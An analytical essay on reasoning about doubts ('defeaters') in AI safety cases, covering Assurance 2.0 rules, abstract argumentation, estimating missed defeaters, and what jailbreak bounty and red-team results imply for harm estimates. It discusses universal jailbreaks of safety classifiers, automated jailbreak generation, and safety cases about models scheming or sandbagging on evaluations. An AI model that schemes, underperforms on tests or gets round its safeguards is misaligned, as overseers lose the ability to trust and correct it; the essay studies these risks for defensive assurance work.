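The defeaters described so far are exploratory, meaning they call a claim into question without necessarily contradicting it. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim or defeater it targets, so its target has the opposite truth value. If the exact defeater is unsupported, its target is also unsupported.

Only an exact defeater can make its target false, because an exploratory defeater and the claim it challenges can both be true. For example, "the testers were inexperienced" is a good reason to doubt the claim that a filter works, but the filter may work anyway. The software that supports Assurance 2.0 doesn't interpret the wording of claims, so a person has to label a defeater as exact.

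### A jailbreak and a replaced filter

Suppose a safety case includes claim A, that the filter blocks hazardous requests, and supports it with test results. Defeater D1 is that a jailbreak passed the filter. Defeater D2 is that the developer has since replaced that version of the filter. D2 is a second-level defeater because it targets another defeater, D1. The table applies the rules to each stage of the dispute.

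| What has happened | D2 | D1 | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests support A and nobody has objected | – | – | True |
| Someone reports a jailbreak, but nobody has checked the report | – | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Logs confirm that the jailbreak passed the filter | – | True | Unsupported |
| Someone replies, without proof, that the developer has replaced the filter | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
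| Release records confirm the replacement | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developer rewrites D2 as an exact defeater, and a retest supports it | True | False | True |

In the fifth row, A is still unsupported even though D2 is true and looks like a good answer to D1. D2 is an exploratory defeater, so it can only make D1 unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still counts against its target. Bloomfield and colleagues write in their introduction that a soundly supported second-level defeater refutes the first, but their detailed rules give that result only if the second-level defeater is exact.

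The detailed rules seem right in this case. Replacing the old filter doesn't show that the jailbreak has stopped working, because the new filter may have the same weakness. To refute D1, the developer has to make both statements more precise. D1 becomes "this jailbreak gets past the filter now in service", and D2 becomes "this jailbreak does not get past the filter now in service". Release records can't establish the new D2, but the developer can test it by trying the jailbreak on the new filter. If the jailbreak still works, D2 is false and D1 is true.

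Replacing the filter to block the jailbreak also undermines A if the results supporting A came from the old filter, because those results don't show that the new one works. A reviewer should then add another defeater, D3, that the tests were run on the wrong version. The last row of the table therefore assumes that the developer has also repeated the original tests on the new filter.

### The same dispute in Dung's theory

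A is much easier to restore under the theory of abstract argumentation that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) defines the theory's basic structure as a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments plays no role. Here the three arguments are A, D1 and D2, where D1 attacks A and D2 attacks D1.

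An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of the set attacks the attacker. In the terminology of *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023), the set then defends the argument. The most cautious way of deciding what to accept, called the grounded extension, can start with an empty set and keep adding whatever the current set defends:

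1. Nothing attacks D2, so it needs no defence. The set is {D2}.
2. The only attacker of A is D1, and D2 attacks D1. The set is {D2, A}.
3. D1 has an attacker, D2, that nothing in the set attacks. Nothing more can join, so the final set is {D2, A}.

The theory accepts A again because D2 has defeated A's attacker. This is called reinstatement. Most logics of this kind include it, though *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* notes that the philosopher John Horty rejects one form of it.

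The result differs from the table mainly because Dung's theory accepts any argument that nothing attacks, so stating that the developer has replaced the filter is enough to restore A without further proof. In Assurance 2.0, that statement must be supported before it can restore A, so the burden of proof is on the person who wants to dismiss the jailbreak. This seems the better default when that person also wants to sell the product.

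Dung's theory can represent the problem with the old tests only if someone adds it to the framework as an argument, D3. A then has a second attacker, which D2 does not attack. The grounded extension becomes {D2, D3}, which again excludes A.

### Why defeaters are supposed to be temporary

Assurance 2.0 doesn't use a formal logic of this kind because it has a different aim. A defeasible logic works out what to conclude from conflicting information, and the conflict can remain indefinitely. For example, the rule that birds fly and the exception for penguins are both worth keeping. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want a finished safety case to contain such conflicts, and they quote a colleague, Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". If a defeater is sustained, engineers should fix the problem rather than calculate what follows from the claim and the defeater together. They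 therefore call defeaters "transient", meaning active only while people are developing or examining the case. The rules only have to show which parts of the case are in dispute.

Researchers also disagree about whether an argument may contain fallible steps. In *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken think it may. In one of their examples, Jan's report that he met John in Amsterdam is a reason to believe that John was there, until we learn that Jan has a motive to lie.

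In Assurance 2.0, an engineer would have to add a side-claim that Jan has no reason to lie, so that the conclusion follows strictly. Rushby insists on this because a gap in the reasoning leaves room for a defeater. Some authors object that real systems are too complex and uncertain for strict deduction. Rushby replies that the uncertainty should go into the evidence, where someone can assess it. For instance, an argument that goes through a list of hazards needs a side-claim that the list is complete, which engineers can judge by how thoroughly someone searched for hazards.

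### Positive and eliminative arguments

An engineer can use exact defeaters to write an eliminative argument in Assurance 2.0. For example, the engineer attaches the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the claim that the light is OK, then tries to refute every reason why it might be faulty: a bad bulb, a bad switch or bad wiring. Refuting them all would show that the light is not faulty, and therefore that it is OK. A positive argument would instead show that the bulb, switch and wiring are each OK, and conclude that the light is too.

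The two arguments need the same information. Ruling out three faults shows that the light is OK only if there is no fourth, which the positive argument includes as a side-claim. Taken literally, the rules in Bloomfield and colleagues don't complete the eliminative argument. When all three faults are refuted, "the light is faulty" becomes unsupported rather than false, because a false value never passes up through a list of subclaims. The engineer would still have to argue that the list of faults is complete.

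The choice between positive and eliminative arguments may therefore matter more for how people think than for what they can prove. At BlackBerry QNX, asking for doubts revealed problems that earlier positive cases had missed. Assurance 2.0 aims for the same benefit by attaching defeaters to a positive argument. It also lets engineers write eliminative arguments if they find them more persuasive.

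### What if every model has a known attack?

New jailbreaks keep appearing after an AI system's release, so its defeaters may not be temporary. If every frontier model has a known working attack, then every safety case seems to be permanently unsupported. Under the rules, a case with one minor open defeater is also treated the same as a case with twenty serious ones, which is little help to a regulator who has to tell them apart.

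Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind had listed several defeaters and argued that the case would still hold in the near future, but it neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody could accept the remaining risks while those defeaters were unmitigated, and they did not go on to assess confidence in the case as a whole.

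Part of the objection comes from confusing two kinds of doubt, which Rushby calls noetic and graduated. A noetic defeater is a problem with the whole basis of the evidence, as when testers used the wrong software, and engineers have to eliminate it. A graduated defeater is a limit on how much evidence there is, as when engineers can't test everything, and they can manage it with more tests or a different kind of evidence. The general worry that someone may find another jailbreak is graduated, so it doesn't make a case unsupported by itself, but a known jailbreak that contradicts a claim in the case still needs an answer.

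The developer can change the system by fixing the filter, or by adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition and blocks it. Barrett and colleagues studied a larger change, using an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The company's safety case reused DeepMind's inability argument and its defeaters. Many of these defeaters would have been fatal if the case had relied only on that argument, but they mattered less once the company added controls on the agent's code and safety features in the robots.

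The new controls brought new defeaters, for instance that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. Of the 18 defeaters in the final list, 17 were unresolved. The authors regard an open defeater as a sign that more evidence or argument is needed, not as evidence that the case will fail. They also changed the decision the case had to support, from whether the company should deploy the agent to whether it should keep investing in the controls and the safety case. An unsupported case can therefore still be useful for a less risky decision.

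Sometimes a claim can be narrowed without losing anything that matters. Rushby imagines a reviewer who demands evidence that Socrates is mortal. Whoever made the argument can redefine "mortal" as living no more than 200 years and cite historical records of human lifespans, which makes the claim easier to support.

Narrowing a claim can also leave it true but no longer useful. In DeepMind's safety case, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't robustly show the stealth of a top human on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use, which is the claim the deployment's safety depends on.

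One way to check a narrowed claim is to ask whether the claim above it still follows. Suppose a developer responds to a jailbreak by narrowing A to "the filter blocks the hazardous requests in our test set". The jailbreak no longer counts against A, but A no longer implies that the system is safe from misuse. A reviewer can attach a defeater to that step, which leaves the top-level claim unsupported again. A claim that a skilled person needs at least a hundred hours to get past the filter might be more useful, if another part of the case shows that few attackers would persist that long.

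**Accepting a residual doubt.** The developer can leave the defeater in place and accept the risk. The rules then treat the defeater as false, which restores the claim even though the jailbreak still works. This makes acceptance easy to abuse. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) limits it to doubts whose risk, based on their likelihood and worst possible consequences, is below a set threshold. Small risks also add up, so ten doubts of one kind might be acceptable but a hundred would not be.

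A jailbreak that occasionally produces a rude poem would probably qualify, but one that reliably gives expert help with a weapon capable of killing thousands would not, unless other evidence showed that such use was extremely unlikely. The top-level claim will stay unsupported unless the developer provides that evidence, stops the jailbreak or finds a narrower claim that still supports the conclusion. This verdict would be correct even if every other developer received the same one.

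## How complete can a list of defeaters be?

The rules of Assurance 2.0 apply only to doubts that someone has raised. If nobody has thought of a particular jailbreak, every claim in the safety case can count as true even though the jailbreak works, so the attacks missing from a list may matter more than the ones on it. Eliminative argumentation has the same limitation. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that the method does not guarantee engineers will find all the relevant defeaters.

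### Why authors miss doubts

Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate judgement from reasoning that aims at a particular judgement. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues worry that developers who write safety cases for their own systems aim at the judgement that the system is safe. Even honest developers can do this. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, could lead them to choose tasks that don't bring out a model's hacking skill, as could the commercial pressure that Goemans and colleagues worry about. The developers would then see no reason to question the low scores.

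Barrett and colleagues compare their remedy to a trial. A defence lawyer argues as strongly as possible for the defendant, a prosecutor argues the opposite, and their biases largely cancel out. Likewise, developers should make the strongest argument they can while other people look for flaws in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The organisation picks a team with varied backgrounds, including at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and experts in frontier AI.
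2. The team regularly attacks its own argument. It can use a checklist, a language model or a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask for the most likely reason.
3. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to write the case, look for further defeaters.
4. Outsiders do the same. They may be testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, who might receive bounties for what they find.

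The team revises the case after each round of criticism. As evidence that outsiders help, Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said they found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

The comparison with a trial is imperfect because even if the two sides' opposite motives cancel out, any gap in knowledge they share remains. Outsiders also tend to know less about the system. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, had only limited contact with the company, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

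The checklist has 19 questions, written for arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Four are about faulty reasoning, such as a key term that changes its meaning between claims. Six are about the future, including attackers with undisclosed AI tools. Three are about interactions with other systems and other safety cases, and six are about biases. Each question comes with an example of a good response. In one, a developer counters confirmation bias by replacing an unusually hard proxy task with an easier one. In another, a developer includes at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing, to avoid considering only the risks that come to mind easily.

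None of the checklist's 19 questions directly covers whether the model might be underperforming on purpose, so a team that used only the checklist could answer every question and still miss this possibility. The template by Goemans and colleagues does include the doubt that a model might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities. Another question on the checklist is whether the developers have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, and they could truthfully answer yes without having found any.

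People sometimes sense a problem before they can describe it. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues treat a decision-maker's unease as a way to discover defeaters. One example is the worry BlackBerry QNX's programmers had about missing code checks.

### Doubts from published safety cases

Developers can also learn from doubts that other engineers have raised. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included defeaters. Few were public, and many papers with partial arguments didn't mention defeaters. They found six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters independently, compared their labels and arrived at seven categories.

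| Category | Example for a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structure | There is no backup transmitter |
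| Adversarial | Someone jams the signal |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The taxonomy lists 18 types of logical fallacy, taken from an earlier classification, but only one type of adversarial defeater, "malicious intent". It is therefore least detailed about attacks, which is where the developer of a widely attacked AI system needs the most help. Gohar and colleagues suggest adding existing taxonomies of attacks on machine learning. They also warn that relying on published cases may reinforce familiar patterns, and that fixed categories could discourage people from thinking of new doubts. They tried the taxonomy on one drone case and left user studies for later.

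### Can language models find the missing doubts?

Early experiments mostly checked whether a language model could reproduce doubts that people had already written down. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, without examples or a description of the system. They used 61 claims from the CERN argument, which had 103 known defeaters, and six claims about a drone's battery, which had 20. Two of the researchers judged whether the model's answers matched the known defeaters completely, partially or not at all. In both sets, the model completely matched more than half of the known defeaters, partially matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15 percent.

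The model had trouble identifying doubts about unstated assumptions. One CERN claim concerns a device that should trigger a beam dump only when it loses a 10 MHz signal. The model's output omitted the engineers' doubt about whether this was the right signal to monitor. This weakness matters for AI safety cases because the possibility of sandbagging is also a doubt about an unstated assumption, that a model performs as well as it can on tests.

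When Gohar and Lutz asked the model for more doubts about the drone, it produced five reasonable ones that were not on their list. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging something, such as birds that attack it, which happens quite often. Their list was therefore incomplete, even for a claim about one battery. The model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including doubts about budgets, but the published results don't show how many suggestions an engineer would have to discard.

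In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to the model. Seven of these asked it to generate parts of an argument, such as a sample claim and a defeater for it. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. An answer was correct if it followed the rules of the notation, so the result shows that the model could use the concept of a defeater correctly. The experiment did not test whether it could find one in a real safety case. In a later thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Shahandashti (2024) had the model generate defeaters for existing arguments, and scored them for similarity to human ones and for reasonableness.

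A group at the University of Toronto asked instead whether engineers found the suggestions useful. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes 171 defeaters that a model generated for the CERN argument and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Reviewers scored how concretely each explained what the problem was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. About 52 percent were concrete in all three respects, and about 5 percent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32 percent of its suggestions. Counting the suggestions that engineers adopt seems more practical than matching suggestions against a list, although engineers may reject a good one because of the blind spot that made them miss the problem.

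The reviewers often disagreed about the quality of these defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) compared two reviewers' scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the two systems and three questions. For example, the reviewers agreed on the "why" scores for cruise-control defeaters slightly less often than chance would predict. Kappa may overstate this disagreement, because both reviewers gave most of these defeaters the top score, which makes agreement by chance likely, but they still gave different scores to 33 of the 75. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the reviewers' scores, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched a human score. Such a program could help engineers sort suggested defeaters,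 but it can't identify those missing from the list.

Models from 2024 or earlier produced all the defeaters in these experiments. Current models are far more capable and would probably miss fewer known doubts, but no published study seems to have repeated the experiments with them.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works, six of them about generating defeaters, and concluded that the studies had not shown that the method works. They object that models may have seen the published examples during training, and that the examples are much smaller than real safety cases. The first objection seems weak for the drone battery argument, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written it and its results were similar. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing the models with people who have a good checklist.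 They ask what the "right number" of defeaters is, since some researchers faulted a model for not producing it.

### Estimating how many are missing

Software engineers estimate how many faults their inspections have missed using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Applying the method to a safety case requires two reviewers to search the same version of the case for defeaters without seeing each other's lists.

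Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 defeaters, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer also found half of all the defeaters there are, then 10 is half the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the reviewers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 defeaters, so about 4 remain unseen.

Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. With 5 shared defeaters, the estimate would be 24 in total and 7 unseen, and with 7 shared, about 17 in total and 2 unseen. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded doubts are the same, which is why Gohar and Lutz needed a category for partial matches. If 2 of the 6 shared defeaters turned out to be different, the estimated total would rise to 30, with 12 unseen.

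The Toronto study comes close to providing real data. Viger reports that people alone identified about 23 percent of defeaters and the model alone about 30 percent, but doesn't say what the percentages are of. If they are shares of all the defeaters found, then the people and the model both found the remaining 47 percent. For every 100 known defeaters, people would have found 70 and the model 77, and the formula would give a total of about 115, with 15 unseen. This estimate is only an illustration because it also assumes that the people and the model searched independently.

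**Shared blind spots.** The formula assumes that the defeaters one reviewer finds are no easier for the other reviewer to find than the rest. But some defeaters are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose a safety case has 10 obvious defeaters and 20 obscure ones. Each reviewer finds all the obvious ones and 2 obscure ones, with no overlap between the obscure ones. Their lists have 12 defeaters each, with 10 in common. The formula gives a total of 14.4, and the reviewers already know of 14, so their combined list looks practically complete even though it is missing 16 defeaters.

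Two reviewers who have the same training and have read the same papers about jailbreaks are likely to miss the same defeaters, which makes the estimate too low. A human and a language model may have more varied blind spots than two humans, but the model learned from human writing and may share some of the human's. If one reviewer concentrates on the evidence and the other on the reasoning, they will find few of the same defeaters, and the estimate will be too high.

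The search procedure by Barrett and colleagues does not produce suitable numbers for this estimate, because each group looks for defeaters beyond those already found, in a case that the developers have since revised. Discussion between reviewers creates a similar problem. A practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) thought the best way to gain confidence was "a big open discussion" between reviewers and authors, which reviewers can have after finishing their separate lists. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how someone found each defeater and what expertise they had, which would help show whether the reviewers were likely to share blind spots. If they were, a low estimate is a poor reason to stop looking, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

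### Does a failed search show that no attack exists?

Gohar and colleagues list "arguing from ignorance" as a logical fallacy. Their example is the argument that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection to relying on tests of finished models.

But a failed search can be good evidence that something is absent, depending on how likely the search was to find it if it was there. Someone who looks in a small fridge and sees no milk can reasonably conclude that there is none, but a glance into a warehouse wouldn't justify the same conclusion.

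Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a certain kind of weakness. If a search that would find such a weakness 90 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If the search would find it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 44 percent. If 95 percent of similar systems had the weakness, so that the starting chance was 95 percent, even the 90 percent search would leave a chance of about 66 percent. Jailbreaks are probably closer to this last case, given how often new ones appear.

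Developers rarely know how likely a search is to find a weakness. They could estimate this by planting weaknesses and counting how many the testers find, but people tend to plant kinds they already know, so the estimate would probably be too optimistic for unfamiliar attacks. More hours help only if the testers try something different. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a program that systematically varies the situations in which an AI agent uses its tools. The program uncovered "more than 20% residual unsafe cases" that existing benchmarks had missed, so an agent could pass those benchmarks and still behave unsafely in situations they didn't cover.

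A failed search for attacks is more useful as evidence if the developer states who searched, for how long and with what access. If specialists spend 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none, that is reasonable evidence that an attacker with similar skills and access would not find one in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence that thousands of users would not find one in a year, or that attackers with better tools would not.

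## What does a successful jailbreak defeat?

Suppose a red team searches for a universal jailbreak for 200 hours without success, and someone else finds one a month after release. If the safety case claims that no universal jailbreak exists, the discovery rebuts that claim, and the developer has to give it up. If the claim is that finding a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person at least 100 hours, the discovery rebuts it only if the finder took less time. If the claim is that expected harm from misuse stays below a threshold, the jailbreak doesn't contradict it, but it changes one number in the estimate of harm, so the developer has to redo the estimate.

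The claim that no universal jailbreak exists is stronger than safety requires, because a jailbreak causes no harm if nobody dangerous uses it. A claim about expected harm is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it needs a much longer argument.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The 2025 safeguards paper by Clymer and colleagues sets out such an argument. Their imaginary developer worries about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who might use an AI assistant to cause a disaster. The argument has four main supports:

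- The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- Tests of the safeguards give a cautious upper estimate of that risk for the month ahead.
- The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the effort goes into the tests. Specialists write a set of dangerous requests that a novice on this route would make. Red-teamers try to get answers from the protected assistant, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unrestricted model). For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests answered against hours spent. Real account bans would keep interrupting the search, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team works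 out how large to make the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

The developer then needs to know how many attackers these delays would put off. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker makes the same requests with or without safeguards, but loses time getting past them. Let Q be the number of requests the attacker can use per day, and E(r) the number of days it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

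chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can use five a day finishes in 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for 100 requests adds 30 days, the attacker finishes on day 50. Suppose 40 percent of attackers would keep going for 20 days, but only 10 percent for 50. The safeguards then cut the number who finish by three quarters, without making it impossible for anyone.

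The developer calculates the expected harm per year by averaging the chance of success over how long attackers persist, then multiplying by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. The developer then subtracts the expected yearly harm in a world without the assistant to get the harm the assistant adds.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the same weak point, saying that red teams can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The curves come from experiments, but the number of attackers and their patience are expert guesses, and an error in those guesses could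 easily matter more than a new jailbreak.

### What a report of a jailbreak should include

"Someone jailbroke the model" is too little information to update the estimate. Five further facts affect different parts of the argument.

| Fact about the jailbreak | Part of the argument it affects | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: how many dangerous requests it works on | The curve of requests against hours | A jailbreak for one request moves one point; a universal one makes all later requests nearly free |
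| Effort: the time, money and skill it took to find | The same curve, and the claim that red-teamers are more skilled than novices | A faster discovery raises the risk estimate; a discovery by a novice also casts doubt on the claim about skill |
| Quality of the answers | The score from 0 to 1 | Vague or wrong answers count for less |
| Spread: whether other people can copy it | The time each new attacker needs, and perhaps the number of attempts | A copier pays almost none of the finder's costs |
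| Time to repair | The claim that the developer corrects problems within a month | A slower repair rebuts this claim |

How widely a jailbreak spreads probably matters most. If an expert takes 30 days to find a jailbreak and keeps it private, most novices still face the full delay. Once the expert publishes it, E(r) is close to zero for everyone, and the attacker in the example again finishes on day 20. Clymer and colleagues plan for this by keeping their red team working after release. The team watches social media and black markets and may use any jailbreak it finds there. A public jailbreak therefore makes the red team's times drop suddenly and sharply, which raises the estimated risk and obliges the developer to act.

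Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their sample parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's attempt takes a long time and most attempts are at an early stage when the jailbreak appears. A one-month repair is therefore fast enough. Both figures are illustrative, and they call the one month arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

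Taking a month to repair a jailbreak is acceptable only when the harm takes long enough to carry out, and that time depends on the kind of harm. If a jailbroken assistant could help someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

### How long can a jailbreak stay open?

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the repair. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get dangerous help from an assistant. The safeguards let 1 percent of them through, and 0.1 percent of those go on to cause a serious harm. The expected number of harms is

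1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 per year

The developer's claim is that this number stays below 0.02. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, and until the developer repairs the safeguards, 20 percent of attempts get through. During that period, harms accumulate at a rate of 0.2 per year. If the repair takes d days, the expected number of harms for the whole year is

0.01 × (365 − d)/365 + 0.2 × d/365

A repair in 10 days gives about 0.015, which is under the limit, so the claim holds. A repair in 60 days gives about 0.041, roughly twice the limit. The claim fails if the repair takes longer than about 19 days. The same jailbreak can therefore defeat the top-level claim at one company but not at another that responds faster.

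The 19 days are a limit for the whole year, so two jailbreaks that each take 10 days to repair would exceed it and bring the result to just above 0.02. The limit also depends on the other facts in the table. If publicity doubles the number of attempts while the jailbreak works, the limit falls to about 9 days. If the jailbroken answers are so poor that attackers are half as likely to succeed with them, it rises to about 41 days.

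A reviewer should also check what period the limit covers. On the first day of the jailbreak, the rate of expected harm is already ten times the limit, so a claim that the rate never goes above 0.02 per year would fail however fast the repair. Averaging over a year hides this breach, and averaging over ten years would hide even larger ones. The calculation also leaves out any harm after the repair, but attackers can still use the answers they already have.

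### Anthropic's tests of its filters

The most detailed public evidence about the effort a jailbreak takes comes from Anthropic's work on classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. No attack got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answers at full detail.

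The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps and can't check the answers. This reason is good for someone who needs help with everything, but weaker for someone who is missing only one step or is willing to use a different jailbreak for each question. The curves in the safeguards paper cover these cases better because they include every request answered.

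Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), puts the number of active participants in an earlier test at 183. It also reports on a public challenge in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

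This result rebuts any claim that the challenge system had no universal jailbreak. It doesn't show how the system would have fared in ordinary use, because participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so no patch undid participants' progress.

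The 3,700 hours are the total time spent by 339 people, about 11 hours each, not the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The challenge lasted a week, so no individual can have spent more than 168 hours on it. An estimate of the effort an attacker needs should use the time spent by the person who succeeded, which was much lower than the total.

Later figures, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), give a better idea of individual effort. The paper tests four systems, the first of which uses the earlier design. It classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets a system to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

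| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| Classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the "none" in that row is true only of the bounty programme. The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version.

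The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the evidence that it is stronger is more limited than the table suggests. If it were exactly as weak as the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

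Whether an attack defeats a claim also depends on how the claim is worded. A footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The attack on the final version worked on at least six of eight, so it seems to meet that definition. The paper reports no universal jailbreak because no attack answered all eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the announcement for a general audience, likewise states that no red-teamer has yet discovered one. Anyone quoting that statement in a safety case would have to specify the definition, because the attack rebuts the claim under the footnote's definition but not if a universal jailbreak must answer all eight questions.

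A jailbreak can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32 percent under another. That is a serious handicap for a novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find others that degrade the answers less. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that every jailbreak will reduce quality by the same amount.

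These tests are mixed evidence of deterrence. Finding a serious weakness took skilled people tens of hours, which would deter people who are only curious. But the safeguards paper defines an attempt as lasting at least two weeks, and someone prepared to spend months on an attack might not mind another 30 hours. Most of the protection would then have to come from bans, patches, and novices being much slower than the red-teamers.

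### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks the safeguards of many companies' models, got past the safeguards of every system it tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The jailbreaks rebut the claim "this system can't be jailbroken" equally for both generations, but the longer time is a large improvement when estimating harm.

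Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the effort needed for a jailbreak depends heavily on the subject. He gives 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer therefore can't use test results about biology to support a claim about cyberattacks. Davies also found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards.

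In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation weakens any estimate based on human hours, because attackers can buy computing time in place of a scarce skill. Three months later, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

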